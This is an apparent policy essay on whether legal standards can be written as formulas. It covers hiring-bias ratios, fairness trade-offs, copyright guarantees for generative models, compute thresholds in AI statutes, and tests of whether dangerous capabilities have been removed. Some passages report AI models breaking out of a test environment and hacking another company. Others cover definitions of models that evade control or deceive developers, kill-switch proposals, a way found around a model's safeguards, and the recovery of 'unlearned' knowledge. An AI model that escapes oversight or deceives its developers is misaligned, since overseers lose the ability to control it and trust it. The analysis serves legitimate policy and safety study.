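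Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 45 of the 100 women who reported their sex, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants left the question blank. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this worst-case assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

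The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency's overall enforcement as more aggressive under a new commissioner.

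New York's formula required only simple division. The law caused more difficulty by letting employers decide whether they were covered and giving auditors a wide choice of data. Some audits used invented test data, including randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats real applicants. The categories are also now uncertain, because the city took them from a federal workforce report that the EEOC (2026) has proposed to abolish.

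### Why measures of fairness conflict

Comparing selection rates is only one way to measure fairness. An employer might instead want qualified applicants to have the same chance of a recommendation whatever their group, or want a recommendation to be equally reliable for every group. If the share of applicants who are qualified (the *base rate*) differs between groups, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy all the usual measures at once.

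The proof takes a few lines. In a given group, let p be the base rate, t the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends, f the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends, and v the share of recommended applicants who are in fact qualified. The recommended applicants consist of tp who are qualified and f(1 − p) who are not, as fractions of the group, so

v = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

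Solving for f gives

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If two groups have the same t and the same v, but different base rates, then f has to differ. The only exceptions are trivial: a tool that never recommends an unqualified applicant, or one that recommends nobody who is qualified. An example with 100 applicants in each group shows the size of the effect:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
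| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 10 | 4 |
| Share of qualified applicants recommended (t) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of recommendations that are correct (v) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants recommended (f) | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The tool is equally good at finding qualified people in both groups, and its recommendations are equally reliable. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be recommended as one from the other group. The other group's selection rate is 0.4 times group A's, half the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.8.

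Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

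The proof does not establish which measure the law should use. It also takes the base rates as given, which is a large assumption. If "qualified" means that past managers gave similar people good ratings, the difference between 50 and 20 may partly reflect the managers' prejudices.

### Can a program apply EU equality law?

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that EU equality law gives programmers even fewer fixed rules to encode than US law does. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be and what evidence proves it. They then ask whether the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

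A program with a fixed threshold for discrimination cannot apply the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice in the 1999 *Seymour-Smith* case. A British rule allowed people to claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition, so the women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. The court thought this gap did not look large enough to suggest discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period.

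Wachter and colleagues nevertheless recommend a statistic that compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for. They intend it to give courts consistent evidence and leave the decision to judges. So their argument is strong against using a pass mark to settle whether a practice is legal, but not against measurement.

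One objection to case-by-case judgement is that it doesn't help anyone who has to test software before using it. Thousands of employers face much the same question, and Kaplow's reasoning favours answering it once, in advance. A threshold that served only as evidence would give them some guidance and still leave the final decision to judges.

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued that the use of some biased software is direct discrimination, for example when it marks people down for a trait that only one sex can have. The law generally does not allow employers to justify direct discrimination, so in those cases a court does not weigh proportionality. It still has to establish why the software treated people as it did, which a table of selection rates cannot show.

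### A copyright formula

To prove copyright infringement in the US, the owner of a work must show that the defendant had access to it and produced something substantially similar. So if two poets who have never heard of each other write identical poems, neither has infringed.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a formal definition on these two elements. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to C. The real model is *k-near access-free* if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

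p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the real model answers x with y, and safe_C(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. The real model may be at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce an output, a limit of k *bits*.

Suppose the safe model would produce something substantially similar to a certain song with probability 2^−40, about one in a trillion. If k = 10, the real model does so with probability at most 2^10 × 2^−40 = 2^−30, about one in a billion. The limit is useful only when the safe model is unlikely to copy. If a user pastes in the lyrics and asks for them back, even the safe model will reproduce them, so the formula allows the real model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

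The definition resembles differential privacy, but it restricts only the model's outputs. A model could store every training text in its parameters and still meet the definition if it never repeated them. The definition therefore requires suppression rather than removal, in unlearning terms.

One way to meet the definition is to split the training data into halves, so that each copyrighted work is in only one of them, and train a model on each. A combined model then gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, with the results scaled up to add to 1. Suppose each model reproduces the one protected text in its half 50 per cent of the time and the two otherwise behave identically. The model that was not trained on a text gives it a probability of zero, so the combined model never reproduces either text. Every other output becomes twice as likely as it was under either original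 model, which makes k = 1.

### Where the formula and copyright law part

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) argues that such definitions are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. They are over-inclusive because copyright lets anyone use the ideas, facts and methods in a protected book, and it permits some uses of protected expression too. When the rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed heavily from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the US Supreme Court accepted that a parody could be fair use. A model that behaves almost as if it had never encountered the song could hardly write that parody.

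A developer may not be able to solve this by choosing a safe model that draws on the song only in lawful ways, because the real model has to stay close to each protected work's safe model. The safe model for an unrelated novel may contain no information about the song, and would then make the parody so improbable that the formula rules it out.

The definitions miss some infringement because one work's protected expression can also appear in other works. Andy Warhol based a series of pictures on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. A model trained on Warhol's pictures but not on the photograph would count as safe for the photograph, yet it could still reproduce the photograph's original expression and infringe Goldsmith's copyright.

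Vyas and colleagues anticipated part of this. They exclude fair use from their analysis and say that a developer should leave out closely related works as a group. That resolves the Warhol example only if someone can find all the related works. In a large training set, finding them is a huge task that depends on legal judgement.

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object to the legal premise, arguing that if a model's output copies a song, it is no defence that a model without access to the song might have produced the same thing. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees and concludes that any protection the definition offers comes from making similar outputs rare.

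Cohen also proves that it may not make them rare, because the limit applies to each prompt separately and does not control what a user can assemble from many. Suppose the safe model answers certain prompts with ten random binary digits. Any particular answer then has probability 2^−10, so with k = 10 the limit allows the real model to answer with ten digits of a stored poem every time. A user could recover a 1,000-character poem, at eight digits per character, in 800 prompts, or in more prompts if k is smaller.

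Another of Cohen's constructions can reproduce a work from a single prompt. It uses the method of combining two models, where k can vary with the prompt, and a training program that stores each work under a description of its ideas. A user who asks for rhyming advice about proceeding in life could receive the whole of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Nobody would deliberately build a model this way, and Cohen accepts that the definition may still be useful in many natural settings. But there is some experimental evidence of the same weakness. Xiang Li and colleagues repeatedly prompted an image model with a picture's original caption and kept the closest result, which raised the rate of infringing copies from 0.4 to 13.6 per cent, though their version of the protection differed somewhat from the published one.

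### Protecting users who do not try to copy

Cohen's alternative definition protects *blameless* users, who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. It is limited to them because no developer can stop someone who is determined to copy. The definition borrows the idea of a *clean room* from the software industry, where a team builds a compatible product from a description without seeing the original.

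In the imagined clean room, the developer trains a model without a work or anything derived from it, and the user works with that model exactly as they would with the real one. A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every user with at most a β chance of copying in the clean room has at most a κ chance of copying with the real model. The comparison covers the user's whole session and final product, so an attack that spreads copying over 800 prompts no longer escapes it.

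Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this if no copyrighted work is the source of more than one item in the training data. With N copyrighted works behind the data, the guarantee is

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 per cent risk of copying would need a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen's article gives about one in a million, which is too lenient under its own formula. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee is barely achievable even for the toast, and unachievable for a novelist who wants near certainty. Cohen says the result is mostly of theoretical interest at this scale and considers it hopeless to clean enough data to train a large general-purpose model. Cleaning tens of thousands of items, enough to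 adapt an existing model, might be feasible.

No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, except that most of us avoid it every day. The practical proposal therefore avoids the question of blame. The developer would pay for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could establish by examining it.

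Cohen accepts Elkin-Koren and colleagues' point that no formula can replace copyright law, and leaves "substantially similar" for courts to define. Cohen's definition is meant to be a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement, so it can block some lawful parodies but is useless if it lets copies through. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to avoid lawsuits, but it would be a poor choice for a legislature considering whether to make the definition compulsory, because the blocked parodies are among the works copyright law is meant to encourage.

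### Effects, causes and judgements of value

Formulas for privacy had an advantage that formulas for discrimination and copyright lack. When a hospital publishes statistics, the influence of one patient's record on the result is close to what privacy law is meant to limit. Reducing that influence may make the statistics less useful, but it does not wrong the patient, so an engineer who is unsure what the law requires can add more noise to be safer.

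In copyright, whether a work influenced a model's output is a causal question, and comparing the model with one that never saw the work is a reasonable way to investigate it. But courts must then decide whether the influence was acceptable. Fair use depends on the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, and courts do not add these factors into a score. Less influence is not always better, since a parody has to evoke its target.

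Discrimination law starts with an effect that can be counted from complete records, then considers causes and justifications, which the count does not show. An employer also cannot simply push the ratio of selection rates towards 1 to be safe, because Title VII forbids using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. Using different cut-offs to bring selection rates of 60 and 40 per cent closer together would therefore be illegal, even though it would improve the ratio.

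## What have AI laws so far put in measurable terms?

Recent laws on powerful AI models also start from something a company can count, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is a *proxy*, or stand-in, for how much harm the model could do, which is harder to measure.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if suitable tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts). Stan (2026)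 reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

Three US states set the training-compute threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost identical definitions, and Dunne (2026) thinks the states deliberately coordinated the three laws. Only California's was in force in late 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin a year later.

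| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | More than 10^25, as a presumption | More than 10^26 | As California | As California |
| Developer's revenue | No minimum | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the main duties | As California | As California |
| Size of harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | As California | As California |
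| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Left to judgement | Which capabilities are "high impact" and which tests are "appropriate" | "Foreseeable and material risk", "materially contribute", "expert-level assistance", "meaningful human oversight" | California's terms, and when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | New York's terms, and whether a developer has "substantially complied" |

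The Illinois fines come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The states define *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of the size in the table from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

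If someone makes a toxin with a model's help and seriously injures 60 people, the number of victims is easy to establish. A court would still have to decide whether the help was expert-level and whether it contributed materially. The definition excludes information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form", so the court would also have to decide whether that exclusion applies. As with the GDPR formula, people who agree on the logic can still disagree about the inputs.

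Developers have to apply the definition before anything has happened, when its numbers are even less useful because they specify the size of the disaster but not its probability. A developer who estimates the chance of a mass poisoning at one in 10,000 must decide whether that risk is "material", much as an expert under HIPAA must decide whether a risk is "very small".

The limit applies to a "single incident". If a model ran 1,000 unrelated frauds that each cost the victim $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit. If one criminal group had organised them all, a court might treat them as one incident. The figure of 50 people was a political choice, and an analysis by a California Assembly committee describes a draft that required more than 100.

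The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes how OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or an injury, one requires a catastrophic risk to have come true, and the fourth covers certain models that deceive their developers. An escape that hurts nobody would therefore qualify only under the fourth, if at all. One stated aim of reporting is to alert the government to emerging risks, so leaving out most near misses is a serious weakness.

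### Why lawmakers count operations

Measuring what a model can do takes extensive testing, which can begin only once the model exists. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model, is known much earlier. Developers have to plan for it because it is expensive, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable.

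When California's technology department recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are close to what Schuett calls practicability.

A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A *token* is a word or part of a word. For each token, the training program performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

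6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half the American one, so the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but does not count as a frontier model in California.

Compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability each year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations this year would be covered in California, but an equally capable one built next year could take 8 × 10^25 and would not be covered. A developer can also train a small model on text generated by a larger one. California counts compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification, but its definition doesn't mention compute used to produce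 training data.

The thresholds also leave out compute used after training. Many models now solve harder problems by working through them at length before answering. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer run may produce a far better answer, but its extra compute doesn't count toward the legal total.

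Part of the difficulty is that the thresholds apply to models rather than to the systems people use. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent boundary between models and systems. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. Under that definition, software that lets a model use tools or work for hours is part of the system, so a developer could make a product much more dangerous without changing the model's compute figure.

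The threshold is under-inclusive in all these ways, but it is also becoming over-inclusive, because cheaper hardware lets more developers exceed a fixed number. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving while the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

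Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, so that the law does not cover ordinary models, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so that the law does not miss dangerous ones. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July, the threshold in the text was still 10^25.

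### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can answer that a threshold only selects models for a closer look. If a harmless model exceeds it, the developer has to do some extra assessment and paperwork. Without a filter, the law would have to impose the same work on every small developer.

This defence is fairly strong in the EU, where the number serves as evidence of systemic risk. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines allow a developer to contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

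In the three states, the compute threshold alone determines whether the law covers a model. A developer cannot exempt a model above 10^26 operations by proving it harmless, and officials cannot add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Calling the threshold a filter is a weak defence in the second case, because no later stage examines the models it misses. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but changing it requires new legislation.

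The states' revenue test narrows the group again. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales could train a frontier model and still avoid the heaviest duties, though it would have to publish basic information and report critical incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the first version of New York's law instead covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. That test would have covered the start-up, but as computing became cheaper, equally large training runs would have fallen below the $100 million threshold.

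### Companies that write their own thresholds

None of the three states specifies how capable a model has to be before its developer must act. Each state requires large developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies as a result. Developers therefore write the technical definitions themselves, and the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

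CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls "trust but verify". The approach makes sense because developers know more about their models than legislators do, there is no agreement on the right thresholds, and a company can revise a document faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Several companies had already published such frameworks voluntarily, and the laws make the commitments in them binding.

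However, a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer says it will withhold a model if a trial shows that the model raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points. Another says it will take appropriate measures if a model gives "significant" help. An inspector could prove that the first developer broke its framework, but would struggle to prove that the second did. California would also let the first developer raise its threshold from 20 to 40 points without state approval, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

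The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of the minimum annual revenue for a large developer. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about following a framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the law, with two requirements that the amended version does not contain. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that developers would have had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under this standard, a court could have found a company's own thresholds too weak. Developers would also have had to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their safety tests.

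Illinois has gone furthest towards checking compliance. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must report any material deviation. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. These audits should help expose broken promises, but because they assess compliance with the statute and the developer's own framework, a developer with vague thresholds could pass every year.

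A threshold can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

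Including expectations is sensible because a company that waits until it can measure a dangerous speed-up may have little time left to respond. But an outsider can't verify a forecast the way an auditor can add up training compute. Another company with the same data could expect slower progress and conclude that it had not met an identical threshold. To fine that company for breaking its framework, a state would have to show that the forecast was unreasonable or dishonest, and the wording of the threshold would be little help.

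### What Congress might define

Four federal proposals from 2026 would handle these definitions differently. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that House members released on 4 June, is the closest to the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it uses the same figures as those laws for revenue, casualties and damage, and also relies on company frameworks. Fines could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost 30 times California's maximum for a single violation. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

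Two House bills would leave the main definitions to federal agencies. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes one of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. The bill could close the gap over near misses, depending on where the department sets the thresholds.

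The other bill, introduced on 23 July, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department's cybersecurity agency would define which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. Fines could reach $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order. A working switch is easier to check than a catastrophic risk, at least for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because an inspector could ask for a drill. The switch would not shut down copies that other people had already downloaded.

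The Senate proposal relies most on judgement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

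A duty of care is what Kaplow calls a standard, and developers might learn what it requires only after a court had judged one of them. If officials could block releases, that judgement would come before release, but they would need some test of what is unsafe. According to Stan, the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests.

The government has already restricted particular models without a general definition of an unsafe model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, after a report that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The restriction was precise, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reports. The department lifted the restriction later that month.

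None of the four proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The Senate negotiators had not published a text as of mid-September. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

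## Can a law require that a dangerous capability be removed?

A legislature could go further and order developers to take a dangerous capability out of their models. Suppose a statute said, "The developer shall remove the model's ability to assist in making biological weapons." An engineer could read this in at least four ways:

| Clause | What it requires | A model that passes it and fails the next one |
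|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer trained the model on no document from a defined dangerous set | A model that works out the test answers from general biology or from clues in the wording |
| Score | On a specified test with four options per question, the model does no better than guessing, which gives 25 per cent | A model that still contains the knowledge but no longer shows it |
| Recovery | Nobody with a stated budget of money, data and time can raise the score above a set level | A model that knows none of the facts but can explain a scientific paper the user gives it |
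| Help | People with the model succeed at a specified task at most r times as often as people with only other sources | A model that knows all the facts, though its users still fail in the laboratory (it fails the first three clauses) |

The data clause judges the procedure that produced the model, the score clause judges its answers, and the help clause judges its effects on people. The recovery clause resembles a definition from cryptography. If M is the model, A is an attempt to restore the capability, c is the budget and s is the highest acceptable score, it requires

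score(A(M)) ≤ s for every attempt A that costs at most c

The budget has to be finite. Someone with unlimited money and data could always teach the model whatever the developer left out, so every model would fail.

### A test of dangerous knowledge

Much of the research has used the score clause. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 public questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it, because publishing truly dangerous questions would have helped attackers. To check this proxy, the team also tested models on 122 biology questions that it had held back as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on the private and public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

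The team also tried out its own unlearning method, which changes a model's internal response to hazardous topics:

| Model | Biology questions, before | After | General knowledge test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (7 billion parameters) | 65.5% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi (34 billion parameters) | 76.3% | 30.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Li and colleagues describe the new biology scores as nearly random, but a law would have to specify how close to random a score must be. If a model guesses on n questions, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the benchmark's biology section has about 1,270 questions, so the standard deviation is about 1.2 percentage points. A model that guesses would score between 22.6 and 27.4 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Both unlearned models score above that range. If the statute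 set the limit at 30 per cent, Zephyr would pass and Yi would fail.

The clause also needs a lower limit, because a model that scored 5 per cent would have to be identifying most of the correct answers and avoiding them.

A model can also score high enough to fail the test without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

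Li and colleagues expected a low score to mean that a model probably lacked the knowledge an attacker would need. They did not think a high score proved that a model was dangerous, because the model might be unable to combine the facts it knew into a workable plan.

### Knowledge that came back

Some early evidence supported that expectation. An automated attack that soon worked on the original Yi model produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after more than seven hours. But Li and colleagues had tried the attack on just two questions, and before the end of 2024 other researchers had recovered most of what such methods appeared to remove.

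Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, first defined what removal would mean. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a developer has really removed the answer (1948), the model's parameters should look no different from how they would have looked had the answer been 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the parameters after training and U the unlearning method. Removal then requires

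I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A value of zero means nobody could learn anything about the answer from the parameters by any method.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including one by Li and colleagues, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy with every method, provided the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. They measured this only on facts that the model could not have learned during the attack, so its parameters must have held them all along. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods and also restored almost all of the original performance.

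These models nearly satisfy the score clause but clearly fail the recovery clause. The difference matters most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A company that keeps the parameters on its own computers can still control who modifies the model and monitor how people use it.

### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues, a team from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to prevent models from learning the knowledge in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text. For another, they discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. For a third, they used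 a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final phase and restore many of them.

The team used two forms of the biology test. One shows the model all four options together. The other, called a *cloze* test, measures the probability the model assigns to each option separately, so the model can't compare them.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average on general tests |
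|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Filtered by word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Filtered by word list, with review in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With this many questions, guessing would usually give between 22 and 28 per cent. Both filtered models would therefore pass a score clause based on the cloze test and fail one based on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain some of the gap. A statute that required only that a model "scores at chance" would let whoever chose the test format determine whether these models passed.

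The filtered models resisted recovery of the dangerous capability through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. Safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used in training.

The experiment also shows why a recovery budget should cover more than computing. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $170 at an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think suitable text would be the bigger obstacle, because assembling it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. A limit of $1,000 on computing alone could therefore be far too weak or quite demanding, depending on whether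 the attacker already had the text.

None of the defences the team tried withstood every combination of attacks. The filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such facts with a search tool could read them without the model, so the model may add little help. It would help more if the person could not understand the facts alone.

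More recent studies support filtering training data over removing a capability later, though they used fairly small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a capability as extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in its main training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. The protein study measures a recovery budget in a single unit, the amount of computing needed to restore a lost capability. It also notes that developers of biological models already filter their data. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans,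 other animals and plants.

A data clause would still need to define which data is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists high costs, classification errors and the many languages of online text among the difficulties. Whether a document is harmful can also depend on its context. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and discarding those documents wastes good data.

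An inspector would have to see the training data to check compliance. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result.

### Does the model help anyone?

The help clause is closest to what the legislature cares about. In early 2026, two studies measured help to novices and got very different results.

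*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

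Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models may have helped with individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

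Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models could explain a procedure step by step, but they were often wrong about which materials to use, and novices may not have noticed the errors.

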